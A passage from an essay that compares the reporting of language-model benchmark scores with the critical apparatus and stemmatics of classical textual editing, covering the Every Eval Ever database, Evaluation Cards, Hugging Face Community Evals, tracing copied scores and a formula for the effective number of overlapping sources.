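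Under these rules, LLaMA-65B's MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 are both valid records, each with its harness named. This is sensible because both harnesses worked as designed. The rules are harder to apply when an error looks like a genuine score. Maintainers may mark a record as superseded in cases of "clear error", but HELM's zero for Pythia-6.9B could have passed for a weak model's ordinary failure until someone looked at the empty answers.

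When all its fields are filled in, a record can show differences that the score alone does not. GPT-5.4 scored 45.1% on CocoaBench, a test of digital agents, with either the Codex or the OpenClaw scaffold, but the whole test cost $111 with Codex and $166 with OpenClaw.

Most records contain far less. Averaged over the 31 formats, 77% of results identify the metric, 27% the service that ran the model and 23% the temperature. Across all individual results, the service is missing or "unknown" in more than 98%. IBM Research reports that model providers named the service 2% of the time and the temperature less than 25% of the time, but the first figure counts every result equally, while the second counts every format equally, however few results it contributed. The share of individual results that give a temperature is probably much lower.

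The source field can mislead too. For 71% of runs, the database lists the source organisation as alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers. The papers' authors presumably ran most of those tests, so results from many different sources appear under one name.

Converters can also introduce errors, as scribes did. If a log from EleutherAI's harness has no numerical grade for a question, the converter records a score of zero and marks the answer wrong, so someone who reads the converted file cannot tell a wrong answer from an ungraded one.

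### Evaluation Cards

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the same coalition built on top of this database. The system adds information about models from public catalogues, and it includes benchmark summaries that a language model writes from each benchmark's documentation. The design draws on a review of 52 papers and interviews with people who use evaluation results.

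The software first has to recognise when different names refer to the same model. Every Eval Ever's list of its most tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet", with 610 runs, and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with 604. Combined, they would have 1,214 runs and take second place from GPT-4, which has 1,211.

Merging names can also hide differences between versions of a model. Reuel and colleagues give "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" as examples of names for one model. But "gpt-4-0613" is one dated version, and a tester who wrote "gpt-4" may have used another. An editor who gave two manuscripts the same siglum would hide their differences in the same way.

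Every score then gets an address with five levels, which does the job of the line number in a printed apparatus:

- The family is a group of related benchmarks.
- The composite is a named collection that includes the benchmark, if there is one.
- The benchmark is the individual test.
- The split is a part of the benchmark, such as its algebra questions.
- The metric is the scoring rule, such as accuracy.

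For example, a reader who looks up the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" finds it listed under the MATH family, the Artificial Analysis collection, the MATH-500 benchmark, its advanced-math split and the accuracy metric. The reader can then see that the score should not be compared with one from a different set of MATH problems. But the hierarchy has no level for the evaluation setup. LLaMA-65B's two MMLU scores would probably be listed in the same place, so the reader would need a warning to know that they measure different things.

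The warnings come from four checks, which Reuel and colleagues call signals.

| Signal | What the software checks | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the record gives the temperature and maximum answer length and, for agents, also the harness, plan and limits | A list of the missing settings |
| Completeness | How many of 28 fields on the benchmark and its results have content | A score from 0 to 1 |
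| Provenance | Whether the developer or someone else reported the score | A label, plus any risks listed for the benchmark |
| Comparability | Whether scores at the same address differ by more than 5% between setups or between reporting parties | A warning that lists the settings that differ |

A record can pass the reproducibility check and still omit details needed to repeat the test. For example, the check does not cover hardware, although changing only the resource limits moved Terminal-Bench scores by six points in Anthropic's experiment.

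The 5% rule takes no account of sampling error, so it is too strict for small tests and too lenient for large ones. On a test with 15 tasks, like the τ-bench experiment in the previous section, each task is worth 6.7 points, so one lucky success is enough to trigger the warning. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a two-point gap between runs is a difference of about 280 correct answers, which is unlikely to be luck but would not trigger the warning. A better rule would compare the gap with the expected variation between runs. Most records lack the information for this, since only 30% of results, averaged over the formats, give the number of samples behind the score.

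Readers can view each record in two ways. The default view uses plain language, and might include a note that nobody documented how the tester prompted the model. The research view lists the missing fields, and might show that two scores differ by 0.07 and that the testers used different temperatures and numbers of worked examples. This is close to an editor's note on a variant, but something other than the listed settings may have caused the gap. If neither tester published a temperature, the software cannot list it as a difference.

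### What the audit of Evaluation Cards found

Reuel and colleagues used the system to audit public reporting on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The audit covers about 102,000 results (101,843 in the paper's abstract, 101,955 in its main text).

Of 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings in the reproducibility check. The maximum answer length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Every combination from an agent benchmark lacked the plan and the limits.

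Developers documented their tests less than third parties did. The system had reports from both the developer and a third party for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. The third-party reports filled 16.6% of the basic fields on average, and the developers' reports filled none.

The benchmarks were also thinly documented, with a median completeness score of 10.7%, equivalent to three of the 28 fields.

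These figures describe what the system holds, which may be less than testers published. A contributor who copies a table of scores from a paper may miss the temperature in its appendix. Some tests don't use a temperature, such as the version of MMLU that compares the probabilities of four letters. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had an automatically written summary, so much of the missing documentation may exist elsewhere. Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps to public reporting and expect any platform that uses the same sources to have them. Their explanation is fair for the sources as contributors copied them, but it does not show that the original testers left the details out.

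An apparatus would usually have no rival scores to list, because 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark had scores from only one reporting party. Each of these pairs is like a text that survives in one manuscript. Its entry could still document the setup or express doubt about the score.

The true share is probably somewhat lower, because the system lacks some published scores, and a model listed under two unmatched names counts as two models with one report each. The count also gives an obscure model as much weight as a famous one. Rival scores are more likely for the models and benchmarks that many people test, which are also the ones most readers look up.

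Of the roughly 900 pairs with more than one reporting party, about 65 (7.2%) had scores that differed by more than 5% between parties. Reuel and colleagues also report a much higher rate of disagreement for metric groups with scores from more than one organisation. Scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of these 181 groups (51.9%).

The two percentages do not contradict each other, because they have different denominators. Many of the 900 pairs probably had no metric in common, since even if each of the 181 groups came from a different pair, some 700 pairs would have no group. For example, if one organisation reports accuracy on algebra and another on geometry, the software cannot compare their scores, but the pair still counts towards the 900.

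The figure of 94 out of 181 is more useful for deciding whether to list rival scores. It suggests that when two organisations report the same metric for the same model, their scores differ noticeably about half the time. But the 181 groups are a small, unrepresentative sample, and some of the 94 disagreements may come from chance on small tests or from different test setups.

The audit also suggests that rival scores would be most useful for agent benchmarks. The developer was the only source of a score for 15.1% of the pairs in agent benchmarks, compared with 0.8% in safety benchmarks. Scaffolds and hardware limits have large effects on agent scores, so a second report would help readers more there than on a simple multiple-choice test.

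### Hugging Face Community Evals

Hugging Face launched its own system in February 2026. In the announcement, *Community Evals* (2026), the company complained that papers, testing platforms and developers' documents report different scores, and that the community lacks "a single source of truth".

According to *Evaluation Results*, Hugging Face's documentation for the system, a submission needs only the benchmark, the task and the score. The submitter can add a date, a link to the source and a free-text note such as "no-tools". If the submitter gives no date, the system uses the upload time.

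The benchmark's owner can specify how to run the test, and the announcement asks that reported results match that specification. This could remove many of the differences in setup that make scores hard to compare. But so few fields are required that a reader often can't check whether a score followed the specification.

Any user can add a score to any model by submitting a pull request, a proposed change that the model's owner can accept or close. The score appears on the model's page with a "community" badge while the request is open, so the owner does not have to approve it first. A "source" badge links to the evidence, and a "leaderboard" badge links to the benchmark.

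Hugging Face's "verified" badge means less than its name suggests. The company awards it when a digital token shows that the test ran on its own computing service with Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. That makes a score hard to invent, but the developer could still have run the test. The EvalEval Coalition gives a verified checkmark to results that an organisation submits through its own Hugging Face account. This checkmark confirms who sent the score, but not how the test ran.

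A model's author has a lot of control over which rival scores readers see. According to the current documentation, the author can remove a disputed community score by closing its pull request. The launch announcement also said that authors could hide results, as InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* reported.

Benchmark maintainers can similarly hide a model from their leaderboard, for instance because they dispute its results. The leaderboard then ranks the remaining models without it, and the model's own page stops showing its results on that benchmark to the public. The documentation does not require authors or maintainers to publish a reason.

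Letting developers remove scores from their models' pages is a serious weakness in a system for collecting rival scores. The developer often supplies one of those scores and has the most to lose from a lower third-party score. Someone does need the power to remove mistakes and spam from a site where anyone can post. The platform keeps a history of changes, so a determined reader may be able to find a removed score and the discussion about it, but most readers will see only the model's page, where nothing indicates that the score existed. Every Eval Ever's rule of marking doubtful scores "disputed" would work better here, because readers would see both the score and the doubt about it.

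Each leaderboard entry has one rank and one score, along with the submitter, source and any notes, according to Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data*. Neither this guide nor the main documentation gives a rule for choosing between a developer's score and a community score when they differ.

The three systems share data. Evaluation Cards reads the records in Every Eval Ever. Another converter, described in the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, copies scores from the database to model pages, where each score has a badge that links to its full record. The converter handles four benchmarks so far.

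Before submitting a score, the converter checks whether the model's page or an open pull request already has one for the same task. If the existing score is different, the converter marks the new one "score_conflict" instead of "ready", and the contributor has to review it. This prevents careless submissions, but it also holds back the variants that an apparatus would list. If contributors drop them, readers of the model page will see more agreement than there is.

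### How close each system comes to an apparatus

The table below compares the three systems with the main functions of an apparatus.

| Function | Every Eval Ever | Evaluation Cards | Community Evals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists rival scores | Yes, and keeps superseded ones | Yes, under a shared address | Yes, until someone removes or hides them |
| Names the witness | Partly; the source may be a website that copied the score | Partly; labels developers and third parties | Names the submitter; the source is optional |
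| Gives reasons | Records settings, and links disputed records to a discussion | Lists recorded settings that differ | Optional note and public discussion |
| Adopts a score | No | No | One per leaderboard entry, with no published rule for conflicts |

None of the systems gives a reason for its choice of score the way the editor of Vegetius justified a reading with *vix latine* ("hardly Latin"). Every Eval Ever preserves variants best, but it is close to the bare repository that Damon criticises. Evaluation Cards supplies some of the evidence needed to argue for a score. Community Evals puts one score in each leaderboard entry without explaining the choice.

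Every Eval Ever's maintainers have good reason not to choose between rival scores. They store results for thousands of benchmarks and cannot be experts in all of them. A researcher studying how scaffolds affect scores also needs both numbers. But someone who wants to know how good a model is still has to choose one, usually with less knowledge than the maintainers have. The database could keep listing both while other people publish which score they chose and why, as editors publish different editions of *Hamlet* from the same early printings.

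### The cost of filling the gaps

One way to deal with poorly documented scores is to run the tests again and record everything. Batzner and colleagues estimated what it would cost to do this for 230,000 results. They assumed 1,000 questions per test, with about 100 tokens in each question and 20 in each answer. Their lowest estimate uses a cheap model. The highest uses an expensive one and adds 60% more tokens for a second model that grades the answers:

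lowest: 230,000 × (100,000 × $0.10 + 20,000 × $0.40) / 1,000,000 ≈ $4,100

highest: 230,000 × (160,000 × $5 + 32,000 × $25) / 1,000,000 = $368,000

The prices are per million tokens. A mid-priced model with a grader gives about $221,000. Batzner and colleagues consider the lowest figure unrealistic.

Even the highest figure is probably far too low. Twenty tokens is about one sentence, and models that reason before they answer write much more. If every model wrote 2,000 tokens per question, the output alone would cost over $11 million at the highest price. The estimate also leaves out repeated runs, failed attempts, human graders and the extra expense of agent tests.

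Agent tests would raise the cost considerably. Batzner and colleagues list the costs of 12 agent runs, six on CocoaBench and six on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Each run cost between $68 and $412, while the highest estimate allows $1.60 per result. The 12 runs cost $2,443 in total, more than half of the lowest estimate for the whole database.

A rerun would add a new score with a known setup, but it would not recover the missing details of the old test. If the two scores matched, readers could be more confident in the old one. If they differed, nobody could tell whether the cause was the temperature, the harness or an error.

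Testers could publish the settings along with the score with much less work, since they had to choose those settings to run the test. The remaining work is putting that information into a form that software can compare, a problem that editors of old texts also have.

Donald Mastronarde is editing the scholia on Euripides, the notes that scholars and scribes added to manuscripts of the plays. The digital edition uses the Text Encoding Initiative's format, which lets an editor label every variant and witness and tie them to exact words in the text, so that a program could reconstruct the text of any one manuscript. In Euripides Scholia's *The XML Structure and Technical Details*, Mastronarde explains the decision not to label the variants this way. The edition still prints the variants and the sigla, but its source file stores them as plain text that software cannot easily parse.

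Mastronarde judged that full encoding would need more staff and a much larger budget, and that its benefit would not justify the cost "in comparison with the value of editing more scholia". According to Digital Classicist Wiki's *Euripides scholia*, the project began in about 2007, and by 2019 the main notes were available for only one play, *Orestes*. Damon finds the decision sobering because Mastronarde is among the most technically skilled classicists.

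The free-text note in Community Evals is a similar compromise. A reader can tell from "8-shot CoT" that the prompt contained eight worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning, but a program comparing thousands of scores may not recognise that "8 examples, chain of thought" means the same thing.

Plain text is less practical for notes on benchmark scores than for scholia. Someone studying a line of Euripides reads a few notes at a time, but nobody can read 230,000 notes about benchmark runs, so software has to find the conflicts first. Still, not every record needs all 28 fields. The tester, model version, benchmark version, harness and scaffold probably deserve their own fields, because they identify the source of a score or can change it by many points. Testers could describe most of the rest in a sentence.

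## Tracing each score to its source

If five websites give the same score for a model, five organisations may have run the test, or one may have run it and the other four copied the number. Editors have the same problem with manuscripts. Between the late eighteenth and early twentieth centuries, textual scholars developed a method for working out which copies descend from which, which they draw as a family tree called a stemma.

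### How shared errors show descent

The German classicist Paul Maas reduced the method to a few rules in *Textkritik* (1927). The rules rely on shared mistakes, because two scribes whose copies contain the same odd mistake probably took it from one earlier copy. When both copied a word correctly, they may have used any accurate copy, so their agreement isn't evidence about their sources.

Two of the rules cover most cases. If manuscript J has all the errors of a surviving manuscript F and at least one more of its own, J descends from F. If G and H share errors that no other manuscript has, and each also has errors of its own, both descend from a lost copy that contained the shared errors.

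Paolo Chiesa gives a real example in Roelli's *Handbook of Stemmatology* (2020). Seneca's satire on the dead emperor Claudius survives in three main manuscripts, S, V and L. At one point Augustus asks what he should say about so many and such distinguished murdered men. S has *ac talibus* ("and such"), but V and L have *actibus*, which makes no sense there. V has errors that L lacks, and L is too late to be V's source, so both must descend from a lost copy with *actibus*. All three also have some form of *fama* ("fame") where Seneca named a type of low farce, the *Faba* mime. They therefore share an earlier ancestor, in which a scribe had already replaced the unfamiliar word.

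With this tree, an editor counts V and L as one source whenever they agree against S. That leaves one source against one, so the editor has to decide on other grounds.

Some shared mistakes are poor evidence of a common source. V and L both have *nimium* ("too much") where Seneca wrote the rarer *mimum* ("mime"), but two scribes could easily have made that substitution independently. Chiesa therefore uses only errors that scribes were unlikely to make independently and that later scribes would have found hard to correct. If a mistake is easy to correct, some descendants of the faulty copy will lack it, and an editor who relies on it will put them in the wrong family.

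### Copies that add no evidence

Maas calls a witness worthless if it depends entirely on a source that still survives, or on one that editors can reconstruct without it. Such a copy adds only the scribe's own changes to its source, so editors remove it before they compare readings.

Counting manuscripts is therefore a bad way to choose between readings. If three manuscripts descend from one lost copy and a fourth descends separately from the archetype, a reading shared by the three is no more likely to be original than a different reading in the fourth. Age is also an unreliable guide, because a late manuscript from a separate line can be better evidence than several early ones from the same line.

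An extreme case is a sermon by Gregory of Nazianzus, a fourth-century bishop. Caroline Macé, also writing in Roelli's handbook, compared 126 Greek manuscripts of it with four ancient translations. The Latin and Armenian translations share original readings that none of the Greek manuscripts has, so all the Greek manuscripts must descend from one lost copy in which those readings had already been changed. At those places, the two translations are better evidence for what Gregory wrote than all 126 Greek manuscripts.

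### What the Sidonius list leaves out

Damon's example from Sidonius, described earlier, shows how much a list of readings can conceal. The full entry in Loyen's apparatus is "cetera F : certa cett. codd.", where the last two words stand for "the other manuscripts". The stemma looks like this, with Greek letters for lost copies:

```
α (the archetype)
├── L: certa
└── β
    ├── γ
    │   ├── T: certa
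    │   └── M: certa
    └── δ
        ├── P: certa
        └── ζ
            ├── C: certa
            └── F: cetera
```

If the archetype had *cetera*, the scribes of L, γ, P and C would all have had to miscopy it, while T and M could have inherited the mistake from γ. If each scribe had a one in ten chance of making this change, the chance that all four did so would be one in 10,000. If the archetype had *certa*, a single change explains everything, and this explanation is more likely unless that change was extraordinarily improbable.

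The argument is not circular, because editors infer the lost copies from errors shared across the whole text. But the argument does depend on the tree. If F descended directly from the archetype and the other five manuscripts all came from β, the apparatus entry would be the same, yet editors would have equal reason to take *cetera* as the archetype's reading. A newcomer with only the list could not tell the two cases apart.

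The same applies to a list of benchmark scores. If four sources report 82% and one reports 78%, but the four all took their score from one test run, the list contains only two measurements, and counting sources overstates the support for 82%.

### Mixed descent

Maas's rules assume that every scribe copied from a single source, but some used two. According to Maas, a scribe probably seldom switched between two open books, because that would have been very laborious. More often, a reader compared a manuscript with another one and wrote the differences in the margins or between the lines. The next scribe to copy that manuscript sometimes followed the original wording and sometimes the note.

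No simple tree can explain the resulting pattern of errors. Among three copies, each pair may share mistakes that the third lacks, so each pair looks like a family. Maas wrote that mixed descent severely hinders the elimination of worthless copies and may make it impossible. In a later edition, he added that nobody had found a remedy.

Mixed copies can also look better than they are. A careful scribe with two sources could correct the mistakes in each using the other. Chiesa points out that an editor might rank the copy above all the other manuscripts, although every reading in it came from sources the editor already has.

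Even when an editor notices a correction, its origin can be unclear. In one passage of Macrobius, a late Roman writer, one family of manuscripts has the meaningless *te* where another has *docte* ("learnedly"). But V, a manuscript in the first family, has *docte*. As Damon explains, its scribe may have guessed the right word or found it in a manuscript of the other family. A guess would make V's agreement with that family an independent judgement, although not an independent line of descent, while a borrowed reading would be a copy.

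Maas offers a partial solution. Readers who compared manuscripts rarely copied obvious damage, especially gaps, from one manuscript into another, so a shared gap is still good evidence of the main line of descent. Chiesa is less pessimistic than Maas. In his view, the strict form of the method fails when descent is mixed, but scholars can still use a tree to identify some families and eliminate some copies.

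### A family tree for benchmark scores

A second score for the same model and benchmark can arise in four main ways, which differ in how much of the work the second tester repeats.

| Origin of the second score | What is new | What it still shares with the first |
|---|---|---|
| Republished number | Nothing | The entire test run |
| New run with the same harness | The model's answers | Questions, answer key, prompt, code, any grading model and often the API |
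| New run with separate code | The answers and the software | Questions, answer key and often the grading model and API |
| New test of the same ability | The questions, answers and usually the software | Sometimes the grading model and API |

A republished score, like a copy of a surviving manuscript, adds no new evidence. For example, Batzner and colleagues quote LLaMA-65B's two MMLU scores from Hugging Face, so their paper is not further evidence of how well the model does on MMLU.

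A new run with the same harness reduces the effect of luck but does little about mistakes in the code, because the second tester runs the same code. In the equation from earlier, x = S + d + e, each run draws a new e but may keep the same d. Ten runs that all gave the grader empty text would all score zero, however well the model had answered.

Separate code can expose such mistakes, but errors in the benchmark's official answer key affect everyone who uses it. If the key is wrong for 2% of the questions, a perfect model would score 98% with every harness. Similarly, if a shared grading model for free-form answers tends to give longer ones higher scores, it will do so for every tester who uses it.

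The API is easy to overlook. Two organisations with entirely separate software could both have published gpt-oss scores under the wrong reasoning setting if they had tested it through the Amazon service that lost that setting.

A new test of the same ability shares the least with the original, but its score belongs in a separate entry because the questions are different. The new test can show whether a high score carries over to new problems. But if a model scores 80% on one set of software tasks and 50% on another, both scores may be correct, because the second set may be harder.

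The tree for LLaMA-65B's MMLU scores looks like this:

```
MMLU questions and answer key
├── Original program (Berkeley)
│   ├── Meta's adaptation: the score in Meta's paper
│   ├── Version run by Hugging Face: 0.636
│   └── EleutherAI harness after its 2023 update
│       (also descends from the older harness)
├── HELM program
│   └── Run by Hugging Face: 0.637
│       └── Quoted by Batzner and colleagues
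└── EleutherAI harness, January 2023
    └── Run by Hugging Face: 0.488
        └── Quoted by Batzner and colleagues
```

Hugging Face ran all three programs itself, so a mistake in how it loaded the model could have affected all three scores.

### Why copied numbers are hard to detect

Maas's method also assumes that every scribe makes mistakes. He warned that when a copy has no errors of its own, an editor often cannot tell where it belongs among the other copies. Such copies are unusual among manuscripts but normal among benchmark scores, because almost anyone can copy "80.3" perfectly.

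Hugging Face's post contains a small slip. Its text gives 0.637 as LLaMA-65B's score with the original program, but its table gives 0.636 for that program and 0.637 for HELM. A later article that attributed 0.637 to the original program might have taken the figure from the post's text. But by Chiesa's standard this would be weak evidence of copying, since another writer could easily confuse two neighbouring columns or round differently.

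Identical scores are sometimes a clue. On SWE-bench Verified, the typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs is equal to 7.5 tasks. Two independent runs with the same setup would then solve exactly the same number of tasks with a probability of about

1 / (2 × √π × 7.5) ≈ 0.04

If two testers report exactly the same number of solved tasks, that is therefore some evidence that one copied the other. The evidence is weaker if both round to whole percentages, because they would then match by chance nearly one time in five. If a program only compares the probabilities of four answer letters, as the original MMLU program does, there is no random sampling, so two honest testers should get almost the same score and a match is not evidence of copying.

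An unusual omission shared by two sources can be better evidence that they are related, as Maas found with manuscripts. A tester who reported a SWE-bench Verified score on exactly the 484 tasks that Epoch AI uses would almost certainly have taken the task list from Epoch AI, even if the score was new.

Benchmark testers have an advantage over editors of old texts, because anyone who copies a score can note its source in a few words. In Maas's standard example, no scribe recorded which source he used, so an editor has to infer it from the errors in the manuscripts.

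### How often release reports copy scores

*The novelty exposed*, the November 2026 audit, found copied comparison scores in 22 of 40 reports, reruns under one setup in eight, and a third-party evaluation in eight.

In the audit's table of individual reports, the coders marked only four of the 22 as copying outright and the other 18 as mixed. Another 11 reports did not make clear whether they had copied any scores, and the coders marked the remaining seven as having copied none.

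A mixed table resembles a manuscript of Proclus's commentary on Plato's *Parmenides* that Macé describes. Its scribes copied books 1 to 3 from one source and books 4 to 7 from another, so an editor has to place the two parts separately in the stemma. Similarly, a compiler has to trace each score in a mixed table separately, which is possible only if the report marks the copied scores.

Only one report, on Mistral 7B, is in both groups of eight. The developers reran all the comparison models with their own software, and the report also mentions an independent human evaluation. That evaluation tests something different from the benchmarks in the developers' table, so it does not confirm those scores. The audit's figure of eight includes reports with any third-party evaluation, so probably fewer have an independent rerun of the same benchmark.

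The audit sampled only from 64 eligible reports linked in the documentation of Hugging Face's transformers, a popular software library. Another 80 model designs in the library had no linked paper, and the origins of their scores may be even harder to trace. Two language models coded each report separately, a third settled disagreements, and a script checked that the quoted passages existed. No human checked the coding. The first two models agreed on whether a report copied scores in 82% of cases, so the count of 22 could change by a few.

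The reports also date from 2020 to 2026, and the count does not show whether copying became more or less common over that period. But it does show that a compiler should not assume a score in a developer's comparison table comes from a new test run unless the report says so.

### The harness that stopped being a separate witness

While Hugging Face was still writing its explanation of the conflicting MMLU scores, volunteers changed EleutherAI's harness to resemble the original program and, in Hugging Face's words, "match these numbers".

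This change was sensible for a leaderboard, because readers wanted to compare its scores with those in Meta's paper, and Meta had used an adaptation of the original program. But from then on, the harness could no longer provide independent evidence for the original program's scores.

Before the update, a match between the two programs would have been informative, because they chose the model's answer in different ways. Afterwards, a match was the result the volunteers had aimed for. If the original program scores weak models too high, as Hugging Face thought possible, the updated harness would do the same, and the scores would still match. The match is therefore no evidence that the original scores are sound.

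The two programs also shared a contributor. A programmer with the username ollmer wrote the version of the original program that Hugging Face used in its comparison, and Hugging Face particularly thanks ollmer in its post for updating the harness. If ollmer had misunderstood a detail of the benchmark, the mistake could have entered both programs.

Cardinal Bessarion did something similar to a manuscript in the fifteenth century. He owned M, a poor copy of Proclus's commentary. As Macé recounts in Roelli's handbook, Bessarion first corrected M from his own knowledge of Greek and of Proclus, then compared it with another manuscript, Σ, which is now lost. He later ordered a clean copy, V, with his corrections written into the text. Where V agrees with Σ, the agreement may come from Bessarion's comparison, so V cannot confirm Σ there. Editors know this only because M survives with his notes in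 the margins. Macé thinks that without M, it might have been impossible to work out where V belongs among the manuscripts.

The old code is the harness's equivalent of M. Hugging Face published the identifiers of the exact versions it had used, so anyone can still run the January 2023 harness and see what the volunteers changed. A reader can't tell from the label "EleutherAI harness" alone whether a score came from before or after the update.

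The updated harness is still somewhat useful as a check, because if it disagreed with the original program on a new model, one of them would probably have a bug. HELM remains a separate program, so its near-identical score for LLaMA-65B is better evidence than a match with the updated harness. The closeness may be partly luck, though, since HELM and the original program differ more on Falcon-40B.

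Any tester can cause the same problem without changing public code. Suppose a third-party organisation gets 70%, learns that the developer got 76%, and adjusts its prompts and time limits until it also gets 76%. It may have fixed real mistakes. But if it publishes only the final score, readers will take it as independent confirmation, unaware that the organisation adjusted its test until it matched the developer's score. The organisation should publish the 70% as well and explain what it changed.

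### What question-by-question records reveal

Total scores seldom contain enough detail for Maas's kind of reasoning. Instance-level results contain much more, because they record the answer and grade for each question. When Batzner and colleagues compared HELM's official records with their own reruns, they could look for the causes of the differences described earlier.

The researchers first had to match the questions. They used a digital fingerprint that software calculates from the full prompt and the correct answer, so even a small change in either gives a different result. HELM's own question numbers show only a question's position in the file. The fingerprints matched in 39 of the 42 comparisons, each covering one model on one benchmark. The three exceptions were all from the product-matching test.

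To confirm that a software update had changed the questions in that test, the researchers rebuilt both software environments. With the older versions of two data-handling libraries, the recipe selected HELM's official questions. With the newer versions, it selected the questions in the local rerun. The set of questions can therefore help trace a score to its source, as a scribe's distinctive error helps trace a manuscript. If a third tester had the same 1,000 questions as HELM, that tester probably used similarly old software or copied HELM's list.

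Maas describes a comparable proof. If one manuscript lost a few letters to damage, and another lacks exactly those letters for no visible reason, that single passage can be enough to show that the second descends from the first.

Pythia-6.9B scored zero on the reasoning test. The question-by-question records showed empty answers, but the researchers needed HELM's more detailed files to find the line breaks that had caused them. HELM had sent the questions to Together AI, a company that hosts open models, while the researchers ran the model with Hugging Face's software. If another organisation's records had the same empty answers, its zero would probably share a cause with HELM's and should not count as separate evidence that Pythia cannot reason.

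Two scribes who make the same odd mistake probably had a common source, but two testers of the same model will probably get many of the same wrong answers anyway, because its weaknesses are the same each time. To show that two test runs share a cause, a compiler needs to find shared errors that came from the testing process, such as empty text, cut-off answers, a strange selection of questions, or a correct answer marked wrong.

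High agreement between two sets of grades is not enough either. Batzner and colleagues extend the earlier formula for agreement between two independent runs to a whole test, where some questions are harder than others:

p̄² + (1 − p̄)² + 2 × Var(p)

where p̄ is the average chance of a correct answer and Var(p) measures how much that chance varies between questions. If a model has a 50% chance on every question, two runs agree half the time. If it always gets half the questions right and always gets the other half wrong, the average is still 50%, but two independent runs agree every time. A compiler who ignored the last term might mistake an ordinary rerun for a copy.

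Even detailed records left some small disagreements unexplained. They showed which answers had changed, but not whether the cause was the version of the model, the numerical precision, the way the software split text into tokens, or something else in the serving software.

### What stays untraceable

Most published results have less detail than HELM's. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) begins with two SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model, one from a paper and one from a blog post, about ten points apart. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, the researchers still did not know which score to cite. The two testers had used different scaffolds. One had used the official scaffold, but its maintainers had since changed its version label, so the version was hard to recover.

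Moghadasi and Ghaderi then audited 12 well-known benchmark papers, eight on agents and four on older tests without agents. They graded each paper from 0 to 1 on how fully it disclosed the details of its test runs. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the others 0.66. The grades came from one auditor who read each paper once, and the sample is small, so the averages are rough.

Knowing which details are missing is more useful to a compiler than knowing the averages. None of the eight agent papers gave a fingerprint of the exact software environment. Several gave a label, but the owner of a label can later attach it to different software, as if a library could replace a manuscript and keep its siglum. Model names have the same weakness, because companies sometimes move an existing name to a new version without announcing it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore want every report to include the date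 of the test.

When testers publish only totals, a compiler cannot tell how similar two runs were. If two agents each solve 400 of 500 tasks, both testers publish 80%. The agents may have solved the same 400 tasks, or they may have failed on entirely different ones, so that their results differ on 200 tasks. The first case would raise the question of a shared source, but a compiler cannot distinguish it from the second using the totals alone.

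Scores from different organisations can also be connected through a shared provider. Suppose two organisations report 71% for an open model and a third reports 75%. The lower score has better support if the first two used different providers, but if they used the same faulty one, a single error produced both of their scores. Few results in Every Eval Ever name the provider, so a compiler usually cannot distinguish these cases.

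A new test run cannot settle the question either, because it would not show which provider the first two organisations used. They may still have logs or bills that show this. If not, the information is probably lost, like a manuscript's missing ancestor, although recording it would have taken only one field.

A compiler has to decide what to do with scores of unknown origin. Maas's rule for manuscripts is cautious. An editor who cannot prove that a manuscript is a copy must keep it and examine each of its readings, even though all of them may be mistakes. For a trained editor, keeping a worthless manuscript mostly means extra work.

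An entry of unknown origin can mislead more in a list of benchmark scores than in a critical apparatus, because many readers will simply count the scores. A compiler should still keep such a score, since deleting it could hide a real measurement. But the compiler should put it under a heading such as "origin unknown, may repeat a score above" and not count it as independent support until someone identifies the test run behind it.

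## What several scores add when their sources overlap

When two testers run a model separately but share a harness, an answer key or an API, the second score adds some evidence, but less than a fully independent test would. Whoever compiles the scores can use a short formula to calculate how much it adds, if they know how closely the testers' errors are related.

### The formula for overlapping sources

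Suppose n testers score the same model on the same benchmark with what they believe is the same setup. In the earlier equation, x = S + d + e, each score misses the true value S by d + e, the effect of testing errors plus luck. Let σ be the standard deviation of this miss, roughly its typical size, and σ² its variance. Let ρ be the correlation between the misses of any two testers. It is 0 if their misses are unrelated and 1 if they always miss by the same amount in the same direction. To keep the algebra short, assume σ is the same for every tester and ρ is the same for every pair.

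The variance of the scores' sum contains n variances, one for each score. It also contains n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², because each score pairs with the n − 1 others:

variance of the sum = nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²

The mean is the sum divided by n, so its variance is the sum's variance divided by n²:

variance of the mean = (σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The mean of m fully independent scores would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the effective number of sources:

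effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

When the correlation ρ between scores is 0, n scores count as n sources, but they count as only one when ρ is 1. For values in between, the effective number of sources cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many scores the compiler collects.

### Five scores worth little more than one

As an invented example, suppose five testers report 79.9, 80.4, 81.0, 81.5 and 82.2 for the same model. Each score has a σ of 2 points, and the testers share so much software that ρ is 0.8. Then

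effective number = 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8) ≈ 1.2

standard error of the mean = 2 × √(4.2 / 5) ≈ 1.8 points

If the five scores were independent, the standard error of their mean (its typical error) would be 2/√5, or about 0.9 points, compared with 2 points for one score alone. But the sources overlap so much that the other four scores barely reduce the error.

The list looks much more certain than this. A correlation of 0.8 means that 80% of the variance comes from a miss that all five testers share. That part moves all five scores up or down together, so only the other 20% makes them differ. The expected standard deviation among the listed scores is

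σ√(1 − ρ) = 2 × √0.2 ≈ 0.9 points

which is what the invented scores have. A reader who knew nothing about the shared software would take 0.9 as the typical miss of one score, divide it by √5, and conclude that the mean is accurate to about 0.4 points. The real figure is more than four times as large.

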